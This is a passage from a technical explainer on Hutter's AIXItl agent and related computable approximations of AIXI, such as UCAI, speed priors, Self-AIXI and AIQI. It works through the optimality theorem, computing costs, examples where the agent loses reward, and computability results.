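For every such p, Hutter proves that AIXItl ≥c p. AIXItl depends on l, t and l_P but not on p, so a single agent ranks at least as high as all of these programs. The theorem also gives the costs:

```
length of AIXItl:   O(log(l · t · l_P))
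setup time:         O(l_P^2 · 2^l_P)
time per cycle:     O(2^l · t)
```

The O means "up to a constant factor", and the constant does not depend on l, t or l_P.

Hutter describes the theorem as easy to see, and the argument takes only a few lines. Let p be a program that meets the three conditions. Step 1 finds p's proof, provided that shorter proofs are padded to length l_P. Step 2 keeps p because it is short enough, and step 3 leaves its output unchanged because it is fast enough. So p is among the programs that AIXItl runs in every cycle. AIXItl selects the program with the highest claim and adopts that claim as its own. Its claim is therefore at least as high as p's for every cycle and every history, as Definition 13 requires.

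The proof uses VA only as an admission test, and any other computable test would work equally well. It never uses the fact that p's claim is at most its true value. If AIXItl admitted every program within the limits, its claim would still be at least as high as each of theirs, but it would follow the program with the most exaggerated claim (derived from the proof). VA connects the claims to reward. The theorem does not establish how strong this connection is, or whether a higher claim means a higher reward.

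AIXItl needs far more than t steps per cycle, so it is not one of the programs it is compared with. Hutter considered a stronger result, in which an agent limited to t steps per cycle is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit, but he doubted that such an agent exists.

### What AIXItl would cost to run

The time per cycle comes from running up to 2^l programs for t steps each. For l = 30 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 1.1 billion × 1,000,000, or 10^15 steps. The setup time comes from checking 2^l_P strings, each of which takes on the order of l_P^2 steps. For l_P = 100, this is about 10^4 × 1.3 × 10^30, or 10^34 steps. These figures and the ones below assume that the constant factors in Hutter's formulas are 1.

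A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would complete a cycle in about a millisecond, but the setup would take about 400 million years. AIXItl would have to act for about 10^19 cycles before it had spent more time acting than on the setup. Even this setup time is optimistic, because a 100-bit proof is extremely short. With l_P = 1,000, the setup would take about 10^307 steps.

The time per cycle, by contrast, is an upper limit, because AIXItl runs only the programs that pass the proof search, and there may be few with short proofs.

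AIXItl is still much faster than the agent with the time-bounded prior. With two actions, two possible responses and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, possible courses of events. For the same l and t, the agent with the time-bounded prior would need about 10^27 steps per cycle, while AIXItl needs about 10^15. AIXItl avoids the extra factor of 10^12 because it leaves the planning to its candidates, which have only t steps to do it.

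Hutter uses encrypted messages to illustrate what exhaustive search could achieve in principle. Reading an RSA-encrypted message requires the two prime factors of a published number, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. He argues that AIXItl could find the factors once and then decrypt easily, but that the setup would take impractically long. A fast candidate could have one of the factors built into its code. If that factor has 1,024 bits and no shorter description that is quick to use, l must be at least about 1,024, which makes 2^l at least about 10^308.

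AIXItl itself, on the other hand, can be much shorter than the programs it selects from. Its program consists of a fixed part, which checks proofs and runs other programs, and the three numbers l, t and l_P. For the values above, the logarithm of their product is about 32 bits. The fixed part is probably much longer, but its size doesn't grow with the limits.

An agent's diagonal environment, in which it never earns a reward, is about as long as the agent's own program. A disadvantage of AIXItl's short program is therefore that its diagonal environment is fairly simple, even if l is a million bits (derived from Theorem 14). The optimality theorem still holds in that environment because it compares claims, not the rewards that AIXItl receives.

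Hutter regarded AIXItl as only a first step towards a computable universal agent. In the shorter paper, he noted that Levin search has the same factor of 2^l, yet researchers have applied it successfully to various problems. He suggested that AIXItl might also work in toy environments. Better methods of finding programs and proofs could reduce the computation required, but he expected that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would be very difficult in practice. In theory, his fastest algorithm offers a way to remove it, but with an even larger setup time.

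### Two meanings of "AIXItl"

Several descriptions of AIXItl do not match Hutter's algorithm. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, defines it as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t. The Alignment Forum's wiki has the same description, under the name of Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. AIXI's hypotheses are environment programs, so this describes an agent with the time-bounded prior, which Hutter rejected. The two agents differ in almost every respect:

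| | Agent with the time-bounded prior | AIXItl in Theorem 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What t and l limit | environment programs | policies |
| Environments that count towards a policy's value | those within t and l | all that fit the history |
| How it chooses an action | exhaustive planning | highest claim of a program with a proof |
| Time per cycle | (A·B)^h · 2^l · t | 2^l · t |
| Rivals | exhaustive planners | all programs within t and l that have a short enough proof |

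The difference matters when an environment takes a long time to compute. Suppose an agent has to predict the digits of π, and the shortest environment program calculates them very slowly. If this program takes more than t steps, the time-bounded prior gives it no weight. The prior may still include a faster program for the same digits, but if that program is longer, it has less weight than the shortest one would have had without the time limit.

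AIXItl can take the slow program into account without running it. A candidate can calculate the digits by the fast method and, given a proof that both methods give the same result, include the slow program's larger weight in its claim (derived from the definitions). Hutter notes more generally that a proof can establish a high lower bound on a policy's value even if the short, slow programs that contribute most to that value are never run.

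AIXItl's reliance on proofs also causes problems that an agent with the time-bounded prior avoids. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* gives an example with a hash function, which turns a string into a code that is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. The agent sees the code before it sees the string. AIXI has unlimited computation and can determine whether any string produces that code. An agent with limited computation cannot be certain that such a string exists, so it may be unable to prove that a model based on the string is correct. An agent with the time-bounded prior could give the model a weight and use it without a proof.

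## Does a higher proven estimate mean a higher reward?

Hutter concluded from Theorem 14 that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, then AIXItl is, roughly speaking, such a solution. He also expects that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. These conclusions are about performance, but the theorem compares the values that programs claim. A valid claim is a lower bound on the value a program would achieve if it chose all the remaining actions. AIXItl selects a program again in every cycle, so the one with the highest claim may choose only one action before another replaces it.

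### A plan that AIXItl starts and abandons

A small example shows what can go wrong (all the examples under this heading are derived from the definitions). Suppose that there is only one environment program and that the agent acts for two cycles. The program's weight multiplies every claim and every value equally, so the figures leave it out. The first action brings no reward. The reward in the second cycle depends on both actions:

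| First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10 |
| Left | Right | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 |

Program A always goes Left, and its value estimate is 10 in the first cycle and 0 in the second. Program B always goes Right, and its estimate is 1 in both cycles. Both are valid approximations because neither overestimates its true value. A is worth 10 at the start, and an estimate of 0 can never be too high. B is worth exactly 1 on every history.

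In the first cycle A has the highest claim, so AIXItl goes Left. In the second cycle A's claim is 0 and B's is 1, so AIXItl follows B, goes Right and earns 1. AIXItl would have earned 10 if A had chosen both actions.

AIXItl still ranks above A in the order by claims. It adopts the highest claim in each cycle, so it claims 10 and then 1, while A claims 10 and then 0. Theorem 14 therefore holds in this example, even though AIXItl earns a tenth of A's reward. AIXItl's claim of 10 in the first cycle is also far too high, because it earns only 1. So AIXItl can fail the validity test it applies to its candidates, even if every candidate has passed.

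AIXItl can also do worse than all of its candidates. Suppose that going Right twice earns 5 instead of 1, and that B claims 5 at the start but still claims 1 if the first action was Left. A alone would earn 10 and B alone would earn 5. AIXItl again goes Left and then Right, and earns 1.

With a longer horizon, the loss can recur. Suppose there are 100 cycles and two actions, Prepare and Collect. Collect brings a reward of 10 if the previous action was Prepare and nothing otherwise. One program prepares in odd-numbered cycles and collects in even-numbered ones, and a second does the opposite. Each program's estimate is 10 when it is about to prepare, since it will collect in the next cycle, and 0 when it is about to collect. In each of the first 99 cycles, one of the programs has an estimate of 10 for preparing, so AIXItl prepares 99 times in a row. It can earn at most 10, in the last cycle,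 while the first program alone would earn 500. Hutter's agent that works for ever and never takes a holiday has a similar problem, but only with an endless lifetime, whereas AIXItl can postpone its reward in this way even with a finite horizon.

These failures occur only if no program within the bounds can justify the second step. In the first example, AIXItl would earn 10 if even one admitted program went Left in the second cycle and claimed more than 1. Such a program should be easy to find in an environment this simple. Program A could keep the result of its first calculation on its work tape and use it to support its second claim, and with l = 30 there may be many other candidates that specialise in the second step. The examples therefore show only that the theorem does not exclude such losses. They are not evidence that AIXItl would usually incur them.

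### A condition that makes claims reliable

AIXItl could avoid the loss by keeping the program it selects in the first cycle. Its initial value would then be that program's value, which is at least the highest initial claim. But it could never switch to a program that justifies a higher claim after AIXItl has learned more about its environment.

The alternative is to allow switching but require more of the claims (the condition and proof that follow are derived from the definitions). Program A claims 10 in the first cycle, although it will receive nothing in that cycle and will claim 0 in the next. Suppose that no program may claim more than the expected sum of its next reward and its next claim. Because claims are weighted totals, this condition takes the following form:

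```
w_k(h)  ≤   Σ   [ M(h a o r) · r  +  w_k+1(h a o r) ]
           o,r
```

Here a is the action the program takes after history h, and h a o r is the history one cycle later. M is the combined weight of all environment programs that fit this longer history. The next claims need no further weighting, because each already reflects the weights of the environment programs that still fit. The condition must hold for every cycle and history, and claims after the last cycle count as 0.

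The proof needs a slightly different definition of value, one that counts every reward an environment program returns before it stops. Hutter's weighted total leaves out environment programs that stop responding before the last cycle, so if AIXItl switched to a candidate whose actions make a program stop, it would lose credit even for rewards it had already received from that program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the new definition, which treats the end of the output as the agent's death, with no reward afterwards. They show that a computation can still approach this value from below, provided no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

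If all admitted programs meet the condition, AIXItl's value is at least the highest claim after every history. The proof works backwards from the horizon. After the last cycle no reward remains and all claims are 0, so the statement is true there. Now suppose that it is true for cycle k+1, and let p be the program with the highest claim in cycle k. AIXItl takes p's action, so

```
AIXItl's value after h
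    =  Σ  [ M(h a o r) · r  +  AIXItl's value after h a o r ]
    ≥  Σ  [ M(h a o r) · r  +  highest claim after h a o r ]
    ≥  Σ  [ M(h a o r) · r  +  p's claim after h a o r ]
    ≥  p's claim after h
```

The first inequality uses the assumption about cycle k+1. The second holds because p is also a candidate in that cycle, and the third is the new condition. Since p has the highest claim after h, the statement also holds for cycle k and, by induction, for every earlier cycle. Switching can no longer do harm, because AIXItl abandons p only for a program whose claim is at least as high as p's at that point, and p's earlier claim was no higher than its later claims could support.

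In the previous section's example with three candidates, C's claim is 10/32 before the first action and 2/32 after going Left without a reward. Suppose its claim is 4/32 after going Left and receiving 1. The 3-bit environment program has a weight of 1/8, so it contributes 4/32 in immediate reward. Adding the two possible next claims gives 4/32 + 4/32 + 2/32 = 10/32, so C's first claim is as high as the condition allows.

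The same proof, applied to a single program, shows that any program that meets the condition is also a valid approximation. AIXItl could therefore replace VA with this condition in its proof search and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The proofs would have to account for AIXItl's time limit, because when a program runs out of time, its estimate drops to 0, and its previous estimate might then no longer meet the condition.

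Powerful programs can meet this requirement. The exhaustive program from the previous section does so if it counts the same environment programs in every cycle and gives each the same total number of steps. After each response it can at least continue with its earlier plan, so its next claims together are never lower than that plan requires. The requirement may be harder for a cleverer program to meet. A program could check its current claim by running itself on every possible sequence of responses up to the horizon, but with two possible responses per cycle and 20 cycles left, there are about a million sequences.

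Even with this condition, AIXItl can do worse than its best candidate. If A cannot justify any claim in the second cycle, it must now claim 0 in the first cycle as well. AIXItl then follows B from the start and earns 1, or 5 in the second version of the example, whereas A alone would have earned 10. Like any guarantee about value under the universal prior, this one does not establish how well the agent does in a single environment.

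### How later work describes the theorem

According to Leike, AIXItl is meant to perform at least as well as the best agent that stays within the time and space limits and has a short enough proof. The example with A and B shows that following the highest claim does not guarantee this for fixed bounds. Leike does not raise this problem in his discussion of AIXItl. He criticizes it for depending on the prior and the formal system, and for being "needlessly complicated" as an approximation to AIXI. He also states that a simpler approximation converges to AIXI, unlike AIXItl.

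Wyeth and Hutter take a different view of convergence. They write that it is possible to prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system, because a computation can approach values from below. They attribute this result to a theorem in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt. Such a result is compatible with the example of A and B, which concerns one fixed set of bounds, as does Theorem 14. Convergence describes what happens as the bounds grow, and with larger bounds some program may be able to justify the second step.

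### The limitations that Hutter listed

Hutter was open about several other weaknesses. His shorter paper already names four in a single sentence, and the later paper explains them.

One limitation is the setup time. Hutter expects the proof search to take much longer than any reasonable number of cycles, so the bound on the time per cycle has limited practical significance. He accepts the factor 2^l in the time per cycle without further comment, as a well-known drawback of running every candidate program in each cycle.

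Another weakness is that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims of value. A program might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to prove how good they are. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any policy can produce good actions without somehow justifying them. But he concedes that this justification might not yield a reasonable estimate of value in the available time.

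A chess example, derived from the definitions, illustrates the difficulty. A chess program may evaluate a position by the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. This can lead to excellent moves, but the evaluation is not a lower bound on reward under the universal prior. To get such a bound, the program could look for an environment program that reproduces all the opponent's moves so far, then show that it can beat that environment program from the current position. If the opponent is complicated, this search may be hopeless, in which case the chess program has to claim 0 and AIXItl will choose a much weaker player that can prove even a tiny positive claim.

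Hutter also points out that a candidate must be able to continue strategies that other programs have started. If a program steers the environment in a direction that suits only itself, other programs might be able to replace it only between loosely connected episodes. In chess, for example, taking over another player's game is usually very difficult, but a better player can easily take over when the next game begins. Hutter expects the problem to cause little trouble in environments made up of independent episodes, and perhaps none in environments close enough to that structure.

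He is concerned about almost the reverse problem, a program that the others cannot easily replace. In the example above, B replaces A too easily, even though A could have completed its own plan. Both problems arise because the comparison always starts from the history AIXItl has produced. A program that would have played very well from the first move may be able to claim only a low reward in a position it would never have entered.

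The remaining weakness is that AIXItl ignores valid programs that have no short enough proof of VA. Leike constructed a universal machine for which, if the formal system is consistent, no program passes the proof search, whatever the bounds.

Hutter nevertheless saw a resemblance to human thinking. A person considers several reactions to a situation, estimates the consequences of each as well as time allows, and chooses the best. AIXItl does something similar, but with rigorous proofs that it finds by blind search. Hutter considered this slower than human thinking, but no worse in the quality of its results. When time is limited, however, requiring proofs can affect quality too, because a person can act on an estimate that is very probably right, while AIXItl's candidates can use only estimates they can prove.

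### The hash game

The post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a trivial game in which this difference might matter. It uses SHA-512, a standard hash function whose codes are 512 bits long. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent sees a random-looking string h of 512 bits.
2. It presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. Button 1 pays one dollar and button 0 pays nothing.
3. Whichever button it pressed, it then sees a string s of 256 bits whose SHA-512 code is h.

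The strings don't affect the payment, so the agent should press 1 every time. A person would probably notice this after a few rounds.

For AIXI, the most important environment programs are those that contain a list of random strings s, calculate each h from the corresponding s, and pay a dollar for button 1. These programs need 256 bits for each completed round, while a program that stored h and s separately would need 768, which gives them an advantage of a factor of 2^512 per round (derived from the definitions). The post's author has no proof, but expects these programs to hold most of the weight, so that AIXI presses 1 most of the time. It might occasionally press 0 to explore.

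In the current round, AIXItl has seen h but not yet s. An environment program that calculates h from a stored string fits the history only if that string produces h. To include such a program in its claim, a candidate must prove that a suitable string exists. There are only 2^256 possible strings s, so at most one in 2^256 of all 512-bit strings can be produced from one. The obvious way to find s is to try every possibility, which would take a computer testing 10^18 strings per second up to about 4 × 10^51 years.

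No amount of experience with earlier rounds helps, because VA requires a valid claim on every possible history, including those the environment never produces. In one such history, a thousand genuine codes precede a string that is not a code. A candidate that assumed the new string was genuine would claim too much on that history, so it follows from the definitions that the candidate could have no proof of VA.

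RSA encryption, Hutter's own example, is easier for AIXItl in this respect, because one pair of prime factors decrypts every message encrypted with the same key. In the hash game, each round uses a new string, and knowing the previous answer doesn't help. An agent with the time-bounded prior, which needs no proofs, could succeed if its bounds were large enough, because one of the environment programs it runs contains the right s. The agent therefore inverts the hash function by exhaustive search. Both comparisons are derived from the definitions.

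The post's author considers an "ad hoc fix" in which a candidate uses an environment program that calculates the codes in all the earlier rounds but stores the current h directly, as a random string. The candidate can easily check that this program fits the history. But the program has to specify the current round number, n, because its rule changes there. Allowing programs to treat the current round as special also means considering others, including one that makes h random and also reverses the payment, so that button 0 pays the dollar. This program seems more complicated than the first, but it might be shorter in some programming languages.

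If it is shorter, AIXItl may press 0 in every round and never correct the mistake. Suppose it presses 0 in round 50 and receives nothing. This refutes the program in which round 50 is the exception, but in round 51 the candidates rely on programs in which round 51 is the exception, and no earlier round has tested those. The author concludes that AIXItl badly handles logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that the agent could settle by calculation if it had enough time. A reasonable agent would assume that the new string is a genuine code, like all the strings before it. Some later approaches follow this idea more closely and test promises of reward against experience.

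One reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that AIXItl should play well because the relationship between the two strings has nothing to do with the relationship between button and payment. If it failed in this game, the reader argued, it would also fail if both strings were pure noise. The reader thought that a more complex game might still cause trouble if the best action depended on whether h was a genuine code. The post's author replied with a thought experiment in which a reliable test shows that the current string is not a genuine code. The agent would then know that it was no longer playing the same game, and would have a reason to reconsider its strategy. In the author's view, AIXItl treats its failure to prove that a string is genuine just like a negative result from such a test. Another reader was not surprised that a formal theory of learning should fail in some contexts.

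The comparison with pure noise does not hold (the rest of this section is derived from the definitions). If both strings were noise, the simplest environment programs would treat all rounds alike, and a candidate could easily prove that they fit. In the hash game, a program that treats the strings as noise also fits, but it needs 512 extra bits per completed round, or 5,120 bits after ten rounds. Programs that make an exception for the current round therefore have far more weight than the noise program.

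But the reader may well be right about how AIXItl would play. AIXItl presses 0 only if programs that change both the rule for h and the rule for payment outweigh those that change only the rule for h. In most programming languages, changing two rules should take more code than changing one, and AIXItl would then press 1 in every round. The post therefore shows that AIXItl may fail permanently with an unfavourable programming language, but not that it fails in general.

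A small change to the game also shows how a claim can drop sharply from one cycle to the next, as A's does. Suppose a new string appears only after the agent has pressed a start button. Before that, a candidate can include in its claim an environment program for each of the 2^256 possible strings s. It does not have to invert the hash function, because each of these programs shows some code and then pays a dollar for button 1. Once h has appeared, only the program with the right s still fits, and the candidate cannot tell which one it is. The candidate's claims are valid both before and after the start button is pressed, but the first is higher than the later ones can support, which violates the condition that would make switching safe.

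## How close can a computable agent come to AIXI?

AIXItl can lose reward because of its proofs and the way it switches between programs, so a different computable agent might come closer to AIXI. How close depends on how far AIXI is from being computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) answered this in *On the Computability of AIXI* using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how incomputable they are. Limit computable problems are the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach by successive guesses. Anything higher requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about which programs halt. They consider limit computability a minimum requirement for a model of a perfect agent, because a model beyond that level could not guide practical research.

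### How far every computable agent falls short

No program computes AIXI's actions, whichever programming language defines the universal prior. The proof uses an environment that contains a copy of the agent. The reward is 0 as long as the agent acts as its copy does, and 1 in every cycle after the first deviation.

Suppose AIXI were computable and placed in this environment. It would receive only zeros, and because its predictions about its own actions converge to the truth, it would expect less and less reward. But the environment is computable, so it has a fixed positive weight, and the value of deviating is always at least that weight. Eventually deviating would look better than continuing, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

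By the same argument, every computable agent must at some point fall short of AIXI's value by a minimum amount. If values lie between 0 and 1, this minimum is about the weight of the environment used in the argument, or roughly 2^-1000 for an agent with a 1,000-bit program (derived from the proof).

For some programming languages the distance is much larger. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives weight 1/2 to an environment built around the halting problem. The observations encode the number of a program, and the agent then chooses between two actions that determine its reward in every later cycle. One action brings 1/2 per cycle. The other brings 1 per cycle if the program halts, but if it never halts, the environment stops responding and there is no more reward. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, whatever the rest of the prior contributes. An agent that always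 came within 1/9 of the best value would therefore always choose the better action and solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. Neither result determines the distance for an ordinary programming language.

### Ties, margins and endless horizons

Ties are one reason AIXI is also hard to approach by successive guesses. Suppose the actions Left and Right are both worth exactly 0.5. A computation might estimate 0.498 for Left and 0.497 for Right, then 0.4991 and 0.4993, and the action with the higher estimate could keep switching forever. Someone watching the estimates couldn't tell whether the two values are equal or differ by an amount too small to have appeared yet.

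Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which, because of this problem, the optimal agent that always breaks ties in favor of the same action is not limit computable. They also showed that AIXI with a finite horizon is at most one level above limit computability.

The solution is to ignore small differences in value. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any ε > 0, some limit computable agent achieves a value within ε of the optimum. Their proof rounds values to nearby points on a grid, so the computation never has to decide whether two values are exactly equal. A simpler rule, derived from the definitions, has the same effect. It keeps the current recommendation until another action's estimated value is more than 0.01 higher. Once both estimates stay within 0.001 of 0.5, the recommendation never changes. The losses add up over the cycles, so the margin in each cycle must be small enough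 to keep their sum below ε.

When the horizon is infinite, Hutter's original definition counts a reward only if the environment program keeps responding forever, which no finite amount of waiting can confirm. As a result, for some programming languages, even agents within ε of the optimum are not limit computable.

The definition also leads to strange choices. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, while another brings a reward of 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 forever. The original definition recommends the second action because it ignores the reward of 1.

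Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward the environment returns before it stops, the same definition that made AIXItl's switching safe in the previous section. If no reward is negative, extending the horizon or running more programs can then only raise the total. With this change, an agent within ε of the optimum is limit computable even with an infinite horizon. ε can also shrink over time, so the agent's value converges to the optimum.

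Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI in some sense as its bounds grow, and these results limit what that sense can be (the rest of this paragraph is derived from the definitions). Running AIXItl on one history with increasing bounds produces a series of recommended actions. If the series always settled on AIXI's action, AIXI would be limit computable. In settings where AIXI is not limit computable, the series must therefore sometimes fail to settle on AIXI's action. It could still end up alternating between tied actions, which loses no reward, or reach actions whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. Whether AIXItl does either depends on which claims its programs can prove. Leike and Hutter's agent needs no proofs because it adds up the rewards from environment programs directly.

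But nobody could run that agent, because it would have to act without knowing whether its current recommendation was final.

### UCAI and environments that always respond

All these difficulties arise from environment programs that may never respond. If the agent knows the law of its environment, and the environment is certain to continue, a policy within ε of the optimum is computable. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) extends this idea to an unknown environment. Its agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), plans as AIXI does, but draws its environment programs from a language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus, whose rules exclude endless loops. Every environment program is therefore certain to respond in each cycle.

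Katayama argues that such a language is rich enough for the real world. An environment that contains a computer can carry out a few steps of the computer's calculation per cycle and store the intermediate results, so it need not finish the calculation within one cycle.

There are still infinitely many environment programs, but the agent now knows how much of the prior's weight belongs to programs it has not run. Suppose the total reward up to the horizon is always below 1, and the agent has run programs that hold 99.9% of the weight. The remaining programs can change a weighted total by at most 0.001. If the weighted total so far is 0.62 for Left and 0.58 for Right, Left is certain to be better. This reasoning fails for AIXI because nobody knows how much weight the remaining programs hold (derived from the definitions).

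The values are real numbers with infinitely many digits, and ordinary binary is unsuitable for calculating with them. For example, the sum of 0.01010... and 0.00101... is 0.01111..., with the 1s continuing as long as the pattern does. A change far along in either number could cause a carry that turns the first digit after the point from 0 into 1, so a program might never be able to output that digit. Katayama also allows −1 as a digit, so the program can output 1 at once and correct the total with a later −1 if necessary. Unlike a limit computation, it never has to revise a digit.

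His first theorem states that UCAI's action values are computable to any number of digits if all environment programs halt. The theorem assumes that rewards are nonnegative and sum to less than 1, but any bounded rewards can be rescaled to fit. Adding a constant to every reward could change AIXI's choice but not UCAI's, because UCAI's environment programs never stop responding.

Ties remain a problem, because a comparison of two equal streams of digits never ends. Katayama's solution is to change the prior slightly and at random:

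```
new weight of q  =  2^-length(q) · (1 − δ · d(q))
```

Here δ is a tiny number such as 2^-64, and d(q) is a random number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many digits, drawn separately for each environment program q. His second theorem states that, with this prior, UCAI's choice of action is computable with probability 1, provided the language has an if-then construct.

The proof uses a version of HeavenHell. For each action b, there is a program that reproduces the history so far and then gives the highest reward forever if the agent takes b now, and the lowest reward forever if it does not. The random part of this program's weight therefore affects the value of b more than the value of any other action. The values of b and another action could be equal only if the random number took one exact value, which has probability 0. One equation in Katayama's proof fixes all later actions in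 advance, although the agent can choose them in response to what it observes. The conclusion still holds, because this program's rewards do not depend on later actions (derived from the definitions).

UCAI can be computable even though AIXI is provably incomputable, because UCAI's prior covers fewer environments. A language in which every program halts cannot express every computable environment, and the environments it leaves out include the one that contains a copy of UCAI (derived from Leike and Hutter's argument).

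### Is UCAI more powerful than AIXItl?

Katayama bases this claim on the range of environments. He describes AIXItl as an agent that considers only environment programs within limits t and l, which is the agent with the time-bounded prior that Hutter rejected. UCAI does cover more environments than that agent, because a halting language can simulate any Turing machine that has a time limit, and UCAI does not limit program length.

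The comparison does not apply to the AIXItl of Theorem 14, which has a wider range in one respect because its candidates may count reward even from environment programs that no halting language can express. Katayama also does not prove that UCAI earns more reward than either agent.

UCAI has no bound on its time per cycle. In the first section's example, the 3-bit environment program took a year to respond and the 5-bit program took a second. UCAI would wait the full year if the 3-bit program could change UCAI's choice. Short programs that always halt can take far longer, for example by counting to 2^1000 before they respond (derived from the definitions).

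Katayama suggests that when time runs out, UCAI can choose at random among the actions whose values are equal in all the digits found so far. He expects it to do better than an agent with a separate time limit for each environment program, because it skips the longer programs whenever the shorter ones already determine the best action. He argues for this but has not proved it, and he concedes that UCAI has to simulate the environment many times in each cycle.

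### Speed priors

A speed prior gives slow programs less weight instead of excluding them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original version in 2002, and Filan and colleagues added a variant that they call S_Kt:

```
S_Kt(x)  =   Σ  2^-length(p) / (steps p takes to output x)
             p
```

The sum covers all programs p that output the sequence x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Suppose a 10-bit program outputs x in 1,000 steps and a 15-bit program does so in 10 steps. The universal prior gives the shorter program 32 times as much weight as the longer one, but S_Kt gives the longer one about three times as much as the shorter. Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, has approximately the same form as S_Kt, with 2^-2·length(p) in place of 2^-length(p), so it gives the 10-bit program about 10 times as much weight as the 15-bit one (derived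 from the formulas). Under S_Kt, all sequences that no program can compute within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t.

Filan and colleagues compare a predictor based on each prior with one that knows the true probabilities. In the table, "polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the sequence.

| | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
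| Errors on a sequence without chance that takes polynomial time to compute | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss when chance is involved and the probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time | at most order √(n log n) | unknown |
| Computing time in general | doubly exponential | exponential |
| Computing time on a polynomial-time sequence without chance | exponential | polynomial |

If the hidden constants in these bounds were 1, a predictor based on S_Kt would make at most about 28 errors in a million predictions of a deterministic sequence. For a stochastic sequence, its loss could exceed the informed predictor's by up to about 7,500 over as many predictions. The actual constants depend on the sequence and can be large.

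No program can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all sequences. If one could, Legg's construction would build a sequence on which its every prediction is wrong. That sequence would also take only polynomial time to compute, so the predictor should make few errors on it, which is a contradiction. Filan and colleagues see the same pattern in Solomonoff's prior, since each prior succeeds on a certain class of sequences and therefore cannot belong to that class itself.

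In 1989, Vladimir Vovk avoided the high computing time by fixing limits in advance on the time and complexity of the probability laws his predictor handles. The predictor runs in polynomial time but succeeds only on laws within those limits, whereas S_Kt does not require choosing any.

These theorems are about prediction and, as HeavenHell shows, they do not extend to agents automatically.

### Self-AIXI: learning instead of planning

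AIXI plans its whole future again in each cycle. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces this planning with learning. Its agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. In each cycle it estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then acted as predicted, and takes the best one. It improves on its predicted behaviour one action at a time, updating the mixture of policies with each action it takes.

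The two-cycle game from the previous section shows how this works and how it can fail (derived from the definitions). Going Left twice earns 10, Left then Right earns 1, Right then Left earns 0, and Right twice earns 5. Suppose Self-AIXI knows these rewards and predicts a 50% chance that it will go Left in the second cycle. Left is then worth 5.5 at the start and Right is worth 2.5. It goes Left, picks the better action in the second cycle, which is Left again, and earns 10. If it predicts only a 10% chance of going Left in the second cycle, Left is worth 1.9 at the start and Right is worth 4.5. It goes Right twice and earns 5. If the game is repeated, it may never learn that it would have chosen Left again after going Left first.

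Catt and colleagues prove that the difference between the values of AIXI and Self-AIXI under the universal prior shrinks to zero on average, in every environment of the class. The proof assumes that, on average, Self-AIXI's shortfall after the least favourable next action is less than 1/γ times its shortfall after the action it takes, where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each cycle of delay. For γ = 0.99, the first shortfall can be only about 1% larger than the second, which rules out cases like the one above. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in unusual classes of environments. They also show that Self-AIXI is self-optimising under further assumptions, but leave open whether any interesting class satisfies them all.

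Self-AIXI is not computable if its mixtures contain all computable environments and policies, and the paper that introduces it lists it as impractical. It removes AIXI's exhaustive planning but keeps the universal prior. Its mixture of policies must also include Self-AIXI's own policy, which is difficult to arrange because that policy depends on the mixture.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* calls the assumptions in the convergence proof unjustified and removes them by making Self-AIXI explore, taking a random action in a small fraction of cycles. With two actions and exploration in 10% of cycles, any particular series of five actions has a probability of at least 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. This minimum never shrinks, so the agent's predictions about such series have to become accurate too. Rewards further in the future matter little because they are discounted. The modified agent's shortfall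 eventually stays below some ε, which depends on how often it explores.

### A universal agent without a model of its environment

The same 2026 paper introduces AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which uses a mixture of programs that predict reward instead of a mixture of environments. From the history, these programs predict only the discounted reward that AIQI will collect over the next H cycles if it takes a given action now and then continues as usual. AIQI takes the action with the highest prediction in most cycles and explores at random in the rest. Practical reinforcement learning often works this way, and the paper describes AIQI as the first such agent with a proof of optimality in general environments.

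AIQI can check a forecast only after H cycles. It therefore uses N separate predictors in rotation, with N at least H, so that each one receives the outcome of its last forecast before it makes the next.

The main theorem states that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays at or below ε in every environment of the class. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's conditions allow exploration in at most one of every 10,000 cycles and require H to be about 920 and N about 1,310. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet this guarantee for every ε in all computable environments, so AIQI needs its random actions. As with other guarantees of this kind, the shortfall does not include value lost because of a trap that AIQI has already entered.

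The guarantee applies only if the mixture of forecasting programs includes the true probabilities of AIQI's own future rewards. These probabilities depend on AIQI's actions, which in turn depend on the mixture. The paper resolves this circularity with reflective oracles, which are not computable. The diagonal argument for randomised agents implies that no computable agent could offer the same guarantee for all computable environments.

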